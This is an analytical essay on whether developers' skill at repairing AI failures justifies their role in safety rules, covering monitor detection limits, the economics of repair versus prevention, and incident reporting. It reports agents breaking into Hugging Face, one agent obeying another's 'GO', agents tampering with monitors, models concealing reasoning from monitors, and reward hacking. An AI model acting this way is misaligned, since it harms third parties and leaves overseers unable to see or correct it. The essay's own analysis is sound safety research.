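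Records of past failures help less with unfamiliar ones. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI removed known categories of misbehaviour from its coding-agent monitor's instructions to test whether the monitor would still detect them. The monitor rated 95 per cent of serious cases at level 2 or higher on a scale from 0 to 4, but fewer than half at level 3. OpenAI's human reviewers mainly look at levels 3 and 4, so in a real review they might never have seen most of the serious cases.

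OpenAI has kept using the method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026, received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. Many of the graders need that reasoning to tell a lie from a mistake, so a model that includes less of this information could appear to have improved even if it hasn't. Tomek Korbak, one of the main contributors to the simulation study, said he was "deeply worried" that models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor, according to the AI news publication Transformer.

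### Forecasting without a builder's logs

The best data for these forecasts is private, which gives builders an advantage over regulators and academics. OpenAI tested the size of that advantage by replacing its own logs with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users had agreed to let researchers publish their chats in return for free access to older versions of ChatGPT.

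Williams and colleagues made forecasts from 100,000 old WildChat conversations. These were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault 63.9 per cent of the time, which is better than chance but not good enough to decide whether to launch a model.

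Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that public conversations from WildChat triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use. An outside group with this dataset and early access to the model might therefore have caught it. Companies usually hide a model's reasoning from outsiders, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0 times. However, errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents than for the rest. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools, so they contain little that resembles an agent's work.

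The people who ran these tests worked at OpenAI and could check their forecasts against its private records. An outsider could make a forecast but would have to rely on the company to reveal whether it was right. Sheahan and Carroll want AI companies to check newer public datasets, including ones with agents, against the companies' private data.

Researchers can also use public conversations to compare models from different companies, which cannot share their users' chats with each other. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned reply. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic developed, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may be lenient towards OpenAI's models. They reached all 15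 models through the companies' APIs, but outsiders would need that access before launch to make a forecast.

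## How much harm can a fast fix prevent?

A fast fix prevents the harm a fault would have caused if it had lasted longer, but it doesn't reduce harm that was already permanent when the engineers started work. A small model can quantify this difference. Because its numbers are invented, it can show how speed and prevention compare but not how dangerous any real system is.

### What speed is worth

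Suppose a fault lasts T days from onset to mitigation. Each day it does an amount h of harm that people can later put right. It may also cause one permanent loss, of size L. The chance that this loss happens at once, before anybody could react, is p. Otherwise there is a daily chance λ that it happens for as long as the fault persists. The expected loss, or the average over many such faults, is:

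expected loss = hT + L[1 − (1 − p)e^(−λT)]

Here e^(−λT) is the chance of getting through T days without the delayed loss. Multiplying it by 1 − p gives the chance of avoiding the permanent loss altogether, so the expression in square brackets is the chance of suffering it.

Let h = 1, L = 10,000, p = 0.01 and λ = 0.001. The expected loss is about 528 if the builder takes 40 days to stop the fault, and about 154 if it takes five. Both times are realistic, since OpenAI needed about five days to roll back GPT-4o and Anthropic needed 44 to finish fixing Claude's routing error. The faster repair saves about 374, of which only 35 is recoverable harm. The rest is expected permanent loss, which falls because the fault runs for less time, so speed can matter even to someone who cares only about permanent losses.

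Even instant repair (T = 0) leaves an expected loss of 100, because the permanent loss may come at once. Only prevention can reduce that loss. With these numbers, halving p while still taking five days to repair lowers the expected loss to about 105, roughly what a repair four and a half days sooner would achieve. If prevention and faster repair cost the same, a builder that takes 40 days should speed up its repairs first, while one that already takes two days would gain more from prevention.

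Changing one assumption at a time can tip the balance either way:

| Assumptions | T = 40 | T = 5 | T = 0 | T = 5, p halved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original example | 528 | 154 | 100 | 105 |
| λ raised to 0.01 | 3,404 | 588 | 100 | 540 |
| p raised to 0.1 | 1,393 | 1,050 | 1,000 | 552 |

With the higher λ, cutting repair time from five days to zero saves 488, while halving p saves only 48. A stolen password that the thief has not yet used is an example of this case. With the higher p, instant repair saves 50 and halving p saves almost 500. Many of the agent break-ins look more like this second case, because they were over before OpenAI recognised them, and a loss that comes sooner than any realistic fix counts towards p.

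The model favours fast repair in some ways. It assumes that the fix holds, though several of the chatbot fixes did not, and that the fault does not delay its own repair. It also covers only one failure. If p = 0.01 for every launch, 20 launches have about an 18 per cent chance of at least one permanent loss, even if the builder repairs every fault instantly.

Gan (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of a company that can use its computing power to serve customers, build stronger models or do safety research. "State hazard" is the danger of keeping a model of a given capability in operation. It grows with time, like the part of the loss that depends on λ. "Step hazard" is the danger of moving to a stronger model. It resembles p because it depends on how far the company advances, not how long it takes. In Gan's model, a pause removes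 step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. Nobody has measured either hazard for a frontier model.

### Which harms does withdrawal undo?

Real harms do not divide neatly into h and L. The essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how much an effect would fade by itself and how much of it people could undo.

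Bad answers are usually the easiest failures to undo, but this depends on what people did with them. Once Anthropic had corrected the setting that put Thai characters into English replies, users could ask again, and a programmer can delete bad code. But a patient who stopped taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice may not recover.

The harm from copied credentials is partly reversible. Their owner can revoke them, as Hugging Face did in July, though this does not undo anything the intruder has already done with them. Copied data is harder to contain. When one of OpenAI's models downloaded non-public records, OpenAI could in principle delete its copy because it controlled the machines. But shutting down a model does not remove copies that an agent has posted online or that a criminal holds, and people cannot change their medical history as they would a leaked password.

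Publishing a model's weights is almost irreversible. The company can remove the download link and release a safer version, but nobody can recall the copies that other people have already made, and those people can keep running them.

A leak of one company's model weights can also weaken another company's repairs. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company has used filters to keep a powerful model safe for six months. The weights of a rival's less capable model then leak, and people use that model to write prompts that get past the filters. Some of them obtain a process for developing airborne rabies. The company considers limiting access to trusted customers, but withdraws the model entirely because it decides that users of the leaked model could hack into those customers' accounts.

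Withdrawing a model stops it from giving out instructions for making a pathogen again, but anyone who saved them still has them. If someone then made and released the pathogen, it would spread without further help from the model. Public health agencies would have to respond, and the developer's engineers could do little beyond helping to identify the source. The engineers' speed matters between the first dangerous answer and the pathogen's release, a period that might last months or be too short for anyone to notice the problem.

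A fast fix cannot reverse a death. Families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, alleging that chatbots contributed to their relatives' suicides. It can be very hard to establish what part a conversation played in a death. If a court found that a chatbot had contributed, changing or withdrawing it might still protect other users.

An AI system that no longer accepts shutdown would be the extreme case. Gan defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. In every other case here, a builder that still has control can at least stop its own system from adding to the damage. After a loss of control, the builder can no longer shorten T by working harder, and a rollback plan helps only if the system does not block it.

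Stopping a system quickly can also cause permanent harm. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a sudden shutdown could lead to deaths in some industries because customers rely on the model. They recommend arranging fallbacks in advance. In one of their scenarios, the company restricts access for everyone except emergency services. Without fallbacks, a company may have to choose between leaving a dangerous model running and cutting off a hospital.

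### The value of keeping a choice open

There may be reason to delay an irreversible decision even when it looks worthwhile today. Arrow and Fisher developed this idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) for land that could be either preserved or developed. Henry applied a similar argument in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) to a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who replace an uncertain future with its average value will take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't particularly dislike risk.

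Their reason is that building the road removes a choice that waiting would keep open. Economists use the term quasi-option value, often shortened to option value, for the value of the information gained by waiting.

The same reasoning applies to publishing weights. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publishing a model is worth 100 if it is safe and −300 if it has an undiscovered dangerous ability, and that the chance of such an ability is 20 per cent. Publishing today has an expected value of 20 (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300), so an ordinary comparison of harms and benefits favours it.

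Suppose that a year of testing would reveal whether the model is safe, but that the delay would reduce a safe model's benefits by 10, to 90. The company would publish only a safe model, so waiting is worth 72 (0.8 × 90). That is 52 more than publishing at once, and this difference is the option value. Even if the test missed half of all dangerous models, waiting would be worth 42. But if the company learned nothing during the year and then published, waiting would be worth only 12, less than publishing at once.

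The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, also argues that delay gains nothing if it cannot reduce the ignorance. A company that wants to wait should therefore know what it expects to learn and how. It may also be able to reduce the losses from waiting by offering the model on its own servers during the year. Customers then get many of the benefits, and the company can still withdraw the model.

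Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that immediate, irreversible development can be right despite the option value of waiting if its benefits are large enough. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had recognised, but can fail when people are very unwilling to shift consumption over time. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes the legal version as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information arrives, though that premium can be too high.

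### How repair changes the best speed of adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI. They model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be a "disaster", meaning that it has many harmful uses. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot go back. A planner acting for society should switch a sector when:

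gain today > chance that a disaster is coming × rate at which it would arrive × chance that the sector cannot switch back × size of the lasting loss

The lasting loss includes the continuing damage and the output that the sector gives up by being unable to return to the old technology.

The planner learns about the risk by waiting. In the numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8 per cent. The example also assumes that half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back, and that damages range from one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption, or almost 60 if the technology improves faster.

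In the model, a more capable technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also puts more of its benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses relatively little. This result depends on large damages, but in sectors where damages are small compared with output, faster growth makes faster adoption better.

Repair affects the chance that a sector cannot switch back. If that chance were zero, the right-hand side would be zero, and society should adopt the technology as soon as it outperformed the old one. So people who argue from repair are claiming that this chance is small.

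A lot depends on whether that claim is true. In the slower-growth example, for a sector with a 20 per cent chance of disaster and potential damages of three times its output, the new technology has to be about 4.4 times as productive as the old one before switching is worthwhile if the chance of being stuck is one half, but only about 1.1 times as productive if that chance is one in 20.

A developer's skill can only partly reduce the chance that a sector will be unable to stop using a harmful model. OpenAI can replace one version of ChatGPT with another in a day, but that does not return a school or a bank to the way it worked before ChatGPT. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once language models are in use in secondary education, it may be impossible to remove them even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. Switching back requires staff who remember the old methods and customers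 who will accept them, and the model's developer does not provide these.

In the model, companies also adopt the technology too early if they bear only part of the damage, which is a reason not to let them set the speed of adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman consider taxes that would charge companies for the rest of the damage, and temporary bans in the sectors where harm would be greatest. Both require a regulator to know something about where the harm would fall.

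Their 40- and 60-year figures are illustrations, and they ask readers to interpret their conclusions with caution. The model covers the use of AI across an economy, so it leaves out damage that agents do during training or testing. It also assumes that society learns about the danger simply as time passes, however few sectors have adopted the technology. The conclusions depend heavily on this assumption, which is also the easiest one for builders to dispute.

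### What waiting costs

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people can discover harms only through real use, so they learn nothing by waiting. If companies can withdraw the technology, it may be best to adopt it quickly and stop if it proves harmful.

A made-up example with two periods shows how much the value of a launch can depend on whether the company can withdraw the system. In each period an AI system brings a benefit of 1, and if it is harmful it also does damage of 3. The chance that it is harmful is 40 per cent, and the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. A full launch loses 0.2 on average in the first period (1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2). If that period reveals whether the system is harmful and the company can withdraw a harmful one, the 60 per cent chance of keeping a safe system adds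 0.54 (0.6 × 0.9), so the launch is worth 0.34 overall. If the company can't withdraw a harmful system, the same launch is worth −0.38.

Builders can fairly use this argument for hosted chatbots, many of whose faults were found only through real use. But it holds only if the warning comes before the permanent loss and withdrawal works. It is much weaker for published weights. Gans finds that a somewhat pessimistic planner may still want to begin an irreversible adoption to learn from it, while an optimistic one should slow down.

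Even when people learn something from a delay, patients and businesses go without the technology's benefits, and some of those losses are permanent too. In one of Gan's scenarios, a company does safety research first and then develops its models at the usual pace. The chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed, but customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two. These figures are based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not on measurements.

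Competitors also limit what one company can gain by waiting. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the release of open weights and subtracts a yearly loss from delay and the harm that happens before release. It also accounts for selected defenders getting the model during the waiting period and for others acquiring a substitute later. If attackers can soon get a similar model elsewhere, withholding this one adds little safety and may leave defenders worse equipped. Hugging Face's experience in July illustrates the risk to defenders, since an open-weight model let the company analyse the attack.

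It therefore matters how much of a release is needed to learn about a danger. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish oil drilling, where a company may have to sink exploratory wells to find out what is there, from research on the medicinal properties of plants, which scientists can do without clearing the forest. AI has dangers of both kinds. Laboratory tests can reveal some dangerous abilities before anyone outside the company has used the model, while dependence on a chatbot may become visible only among real users. With a hosted model, a company can start with a small share of users and stop if something goes wrong. It can't do this when it releases the weights, because anyone who downloads them can make any number of copies.

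## Do recoverable failures prepare developers for unrecoverable ones?

Recoverable failures prepare developers for later failures with the same cause, if somebody notices the first failure and acts on it in time. OpenAI did some of this after July 2026 by extending its monitoring and holding back a model before release. But developers learn little from failures they can't see, and by November, employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were describing unreleased models that concealed their reasoning.

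### The case for learning from mistakes

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting and preventing harms, usually through a central authority. Resilience means coping with harms once they appear and learning from them. Banning a risky medicine is anticipation, while having a drug industry that can respond to a new disease is resilience. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on Wildavsky, quotes his summary of the choice: "trial and error, and trial without error."

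Wildavsky thought resilience was usually better than prevention. Many dangers are unexpected, so a society that spends heavily on preventing the ones it expects may have little left for the others. He also argued that wealth protects people, because it buys better food and medical care. A safety rule that makes people poorer can therefore cause more deaths than it prevents. *Risks in the Modern World*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, stresses this point.

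OpenAI applies similar reasoning to AI in its policy of iterative deployment. It releases stronger models in steps so that it and everyone else can learn from each model before the next arrives. If every step is small, the worst failure of a new model should be only slightly worse than failures people have already handled.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a fuller argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They point out that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. So a dangerous tendency to take orders too literally would show up while the robot's mistakes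 did little harm.

Resilience, as Narayanan and Kapoor define it, includes both quick repair and steps that people take before any harm occurs, such as building early warning systems, requiring incident reports and protecting whistleblowers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they do oppose exceptional state power over the technology. Downes, a writer on education and technology who disagrees with them, quotes their objection that such interventions respond to "anticipated harms rather than realized or demonstrated ones".

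### The case against waiting for mistakes

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that learning by trial and error fails for existential risks, which he defined as those that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People learned to manage epidemics, car accidents and poisonous foods this way because humanity survived each mistake. Nobody could apply the lesson of an existential disaster, so Bostrom called the reactive approach "unworkable". He wanted people to look for new types of threat in advance and accept the sacrifices needed to prevent them.

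Bostrom also gave an economic reason to doubt that companies will do this unprompted. Everyone benefits from a lower risk of extinction, including people who paid nothing towards it, so the market will probably supply too little protection. A chatbot company has a stronger commercial reason to fix faults that its customers complain about than to reduce this risk.

All this shows only that people cannot learn from an existential disaster itself. They might still learn from smaller failures beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares address that possibility in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument has four steps:

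1. "Before" is the period when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, so researchers can test it, fail and try again.
2. "After" begins when an AI, or a group of them, could kill everyone if it preferred to.
3. Methods that researchers developed Before have to work After on the first attempt.
4. No test Before fully reproduces the conditions After, because the AI in the test does not have a real opportunity to take over.

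Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to choosing a dictator. You could test your colleague Bob by letting him play dictator of a small town, but the townspeople could still overpower him, so his good behaviour would reveal little about what he would do with an army.

Developers could try to convince an AI that it has a chance to seize power, and train it not to take that chance. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this works only on an AI weak enough to be fooled. They argue that an AI capable of seizing power would understand its real options in detail, perhaps because it had created them.

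They accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, citing space probes. But those engineers had strong theories, which AI researchers lack. Even a strong theory can fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics made very accurate predictions at everyday speeds, and one of the few hints that it would fail near the speed of light was a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit. A regulator relying on Newton's mechanics would have found it hard to forbid a project because of that anomaly.

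### Where the two sides disagree

The two sides of this debate agree on more than it may seem, since neither proposes learning from extinction. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Ten years before his book, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could spread through a system and cause catastrophe, people would have to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover".

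Narayanan and Kapoor think the most dangerous failures will generally appear first in smaller, visible forms with the same cause. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, think the decisive failure may depend on an opportunity that no earlier system had.

Gradual progress does not settle whether recoverable failures prepare developers for unrecoverable ones. A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argued that however slowly developers proceed, they still have to generalise from failures they can learn from to failure that "kills the observer". Another participant replied that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Conditions always differ somewhat between a test and real use, and the first commenter's argument does not show that this particular difference will matter.

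The reply is fair, but people can take a machine to Australia and bring it home if it breaks. They can't run that kind of trial on a system that can resist correction, though they can spend more time working with systems close to that point. In the discussion of *The Problem*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, one commenter judged that three years of working with near-human AI would make a takeover about three times less likely. That is one person's estimate, but it shows why the pace of development matters to both sides.

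Steps can also be less even than iterative deployment assumes. In an essay OpenAI published in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company's models began to improve rapidly in mathematics and cybersecurity once training reached a certain quality. Developers had not known beforehand which abilities would appear.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the question. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to putting risks in this category and then giving them low priority. The asteroid is also a convenient example, because astronomers could measure its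 path before it arrived. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the most informative measurement of an AI's intentions comes only when the AI could act on them.

The July attack provides some evidence for each side. It involved reward hacking, and a well-known small example of that dates from about a decade ago, when a game-playing agent in a boat race circled to hit the same targets for points instead of finishing. OpenAI used the boat to illustrate the behaviour behind the attack, and Narayanan and Kapoor had used it a year earlier. The serious failure had a harmless and highly visible forerunner, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but knowing about it for about a decade did not prevent the attack.

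Narayanan and Kapoor also expected agents trained this way to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended, real-world settings. The July agents were ineffective, because their attack did nothing for their scores, but they were also dangerous, because they broke into another company. Nobody had decided they were reliable enough to have access to Hugging Face's servers. They took that access during a test, a stage that the argument about cautious adoption treats as safe.

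In Narayanan and Kapoor's defence, the agents were running without many of the protections that models have when customers use them. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software. That supports the idea that several layers of protection help, as long as the developer also uses them during testing.

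### What has to happen for a lesson to transfer

A failure today helps prevent a worse one later only if four things are true. Each has been false in at least one recoverable case:

- Somebody sees the failure. OpenAI did not notice an agent's cryptocurrency payment for at least 67 days.
- Somebody finds its cause. OpenAI's staff rebuilt a server in early July without knowing why agents had taken control of it, and the agents were back on the internet within two days.
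- The later failure has the same cause. xAI's promise to stop employees from changing Grok's prompt alone had no bearing on a photo editor that could undress people.
- Somebody acts before the next system is in training or use. OpenAI traced the goblin habit to a reward signal after GPT-5.5 had started training.

A lesson transfers only if four conditions hold, so the chance that it transfers is the product of four probabilities, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold. If each probability is 90 per cent, that chance is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, and about a third of the lessons would not transfer.

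When chatbot developers miss a lesson, they usually face another embarrassing month and then try again. A record of successful repairs can therefore be too reassuring. It may include several cases where developers failed to learn but the failure happened to do little harm, and an unrecoverable failure would allow no second attempt.

Recoverable failures are more likely to prepare developers for unrecoverable ones if developers learn general habits from them as well as specific fixes. Knowing who has the authority to stop a run, for example, is useful whatever the cause of the next failure, though somebody still has to notice that failure.

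### Failures that stay hidden during tests

A model that behaves well only while it is being watched does not meet the first condition, and skilled repair can then make it look better than it is. Suppose a model has 100 faults, tests reveal only 90 of them, and its developers fix 81 of those. The next tests find nine faults, but 19 remain, and more than half of them are hidden.

Training can make this worse if a developer penalises only the misbehaviour that its monitor catches, because a model can then improve its score by hiding what it does as well as by behaving well.

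Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, though an important one. Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and add protections outside the model. This view was reasonable in the case of the July agents, because OpenAI found the evidence it needed in their written reasoning.

The position is harder to defend if models stop leaving such evidence. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises a report by Axios on 24 November 2026. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal discussions, who said that models increasingly concealed their reasoning and that the most advanced internal systems gave deceptive explanations meant to satisfy human monitors. One researcher, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and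 Anthropic models are...*, expected models smarter than people to "trick us successfully" and said that many of the safety schemes used so far would then stop working.

These claims come from unnamed employees, and the many articles that repeat them rely on one investigation. They also concern concealment that somebody caught. Staff who catch a model giving a false explanation can learn from the failure, but they cannot tell from the cases they caught how many they missed.

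### What OpenAI changed after July

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and changed much more than the servers involved. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested smaller ones. It also moved staff to security and alignment work, and acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research.

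It also closed the gap in monitoring. The company now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in Astra's class, the rule also covers every other use that involves tools.

Some of the changes address causes. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began when agents generalised from training in which they were meant to cooperate. In July, one agent stopped because it doubted whether it should run code on Hugging Face's system, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. OpenAI is now training models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. It is also expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising an impossible task and stopping safely.

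This is what repair turning into prevention would look like, but it began late, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a blog essay, argues that little about the attack was new and asks why it got people's attention when earlier incidents had not. The likely answer is that it had an outside victim and became public. If so, developers had mostly lacked a reason to act, since earlier incidents had already taught them much of what they needed to know.

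Commercial pressure also continued. A week after OpenAI admitted its role, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to push for a quick rollout of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

OpenAI's treatment of Astra is better evidence of prevention. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, the company paused work on the model because it had passed a "critical threshold" in cyber capability, and Astra was not the model that had breached Hugging Face. OpenAI was responding to what Astra could do, before Astra had attacked anyone. But the July breach was so recent that it is impossible to know whether the measurement alone would have led OpenAI to pause.

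In September OpenAI went further and withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). On 17 November, 50 days after that report, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use and integration into other products, according to the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026).

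Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was prevention, because OpenAI acted before the public could use it. Whether the delay made the public safer depends on how much better GPT-6.2 behaves. Giving both models the same tests, including some that OpenAI did not use while improving GPT-6.2, would give a good indication. Without that comparison, the seven-week delay is useful evidence that OpenAI will accept a setback, but not that it solved the problem.

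Withholding a model from customers would also not have stopped the July attack, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that led it. Anthropic likewise told Axios in November that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The October cases, in which agents tampered with their own monitors, suggest that OpenAI had become better at seeing failures but still had difficulty finding their causes.

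After July, prevention followed repair, but only once agents had harmed another company. That order is tolerable for a failure of that size, because Hugging Face recovered and OpenAI's later models should be less likely to repeat the attack. Repairing first and preventing later would be useless for a failure from which nobody recovers, unless it shares a cause with the smaller failure and developers have already found and removed that cause.

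### The limit that Pachocki proposed

The reports in November suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic were building more capable models faster than they were learning to control them. According to Exame, employees said the companies' next models surpassed anything yet released in mathematics, science and AI research but were harder to control in internal tests. Some staff wanted to keep future models inside the companies or stop training stronger ones, while others thought the problem was fixable. Anthropic delayed a stage of pretraining to strengthen safety and paused some tests that gave models internet access, but neither company announced a general halt.

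On 22 November Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reported his warning that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027. That would leave less time to study one system before the next was ready, so even a lesson developers fully understood might come too late to use.

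Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ]

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a score that developers agree not to go below.

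Such a limit is attractive because nobody has to predict the next failure. Developers would stop because a model had become generally more capable, before learning which new abilities it had. The proposal is therefore a form of anticipation that suits people who admit they are bad at forecasting specific faults.

A limit on perplexity would be difficult to apply. Companies would need a common test text that none of them had trained on, and a way to compare models that divide text into tokens differently. The limit could also miss abilities and habits that a model acquires in reinforcement learning, where much of the behaviour behind the July attack developed. Pachocki allowed for "other measurements", which would have to detect those abilities and habits.

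Altman endorsed the idea and called for shared norms on evaluating frontier models and challenging their safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common industry standard* reported that he wanted this done by the time models are first used. If "first used" includes use inside the company, the norms would apply to models like the one that attacked Hugging Face. Pachocki did not specify the first limit or when it should take effect.

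## Does skill at fixing failures justify a leading role in writing safety rules?

Skill at fixing failures gives builders a good claim to help write rules on reporting and handling incidents, and a weaker claim to help design tests. It gives them no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept or whether a company may build a system.

A builder can help write a rule in three ways. It gives evidence when it hands over logs, timelines and the results of its repairs. It drafts when it proposes the wording of a rule or the content of a test. It decides when it has the final say on the rule or on whether a model passes. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, shows that governments can keep these roles apart. Independent experts wrote it, AI companies commented on drafts and attended workshops, and the Commission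 judged whether the result was adequate. Companies could then choose whether to sign, and Meta refused.

### Reporting and handling incidents

People who have handled an incident know things that outsiders drafting a rule could easily miss. For example, a company often stops a fault before it understands the cause, so a rule that requires a full explanation at once will produce late reports or guesses. The EU code allows for this by having companies send a short first report, update it at least every four weeks, and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

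Two American states have also set deadlines:

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
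| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment | When the developer becomes aware that its model was involved |

All these deadlines run from when the company recognises the problem. OpenAI could have met every one after the Hugging Face attack, because it went public within about a day of learning that its agents were responsible. The 54 days between the agents' first forbidden internet access and the alert that led OpenAI to shut down the evaluation would not have counted. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 10 to 40 days to tell the government, which would have been too long under New York's rule if the rule had been in force and had covered the incident.

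The timelines of past repairs suggest that safety rules could be improved by requiring companies to report when the behaviour began, when the first alert came and why staff dismissed it. Engineers who have reconstructed an incident can advise on which of those dates a company can reliably determine.

Defining an incident is harder. Most of SB 53's definition concerns events that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody reported an injury from the Hugging Face attack, so whether California would have required a report probably depends on the deception clause, and lawyers could argue it either way.

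*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) warns that defining which incidents companies must report can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later that definition was still not settled. Khan's paper, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, critiques a blueprint for federal rules that OpenAI published in June 2026, and reproduces much of its text. One clause asks companies to report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". Unless "deployed" includes use inside the company, this rule would not have covered the July attack, the worst incident in OpenAI's record. The wording was probably an oversight, since OpenAI wrote the clause before the attack. But a company that must report incidents has a reason to prefer a narrow definition, so somebody else should settle it.

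A reporting duty also depends on the company noticing and admitting that something happened, and outside audits are one way to check. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* lists independent audits among the core elements of state law, alongside published risk assessments and incident reports. SB 53 does not require outside audits, but Illinois' SB 315, which Amodei says Anthropic helped pass in early 2026, provides for them.

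How much an audit reveals depends on what the auditor checks and who pays for it. Under OpenAI's federal blueprint, each large developer would hire its own auditor every year. Khan objects that the auditor would depend on the company for its fee and would test whether the company had followed its own safety framework. A company that had promised little could therefore pass. She suggests rotating auditors or having someone other than the company select them.

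### What to test before release

A developer can turn each fault it repairs into a test for the next model, as OpenAI did when it added sycophancy tests to its launch process. This experience is useful to anyone designing tests. But a company will tend to test for faults it has already had, and if it writes the test, it can also train a model to pass it.

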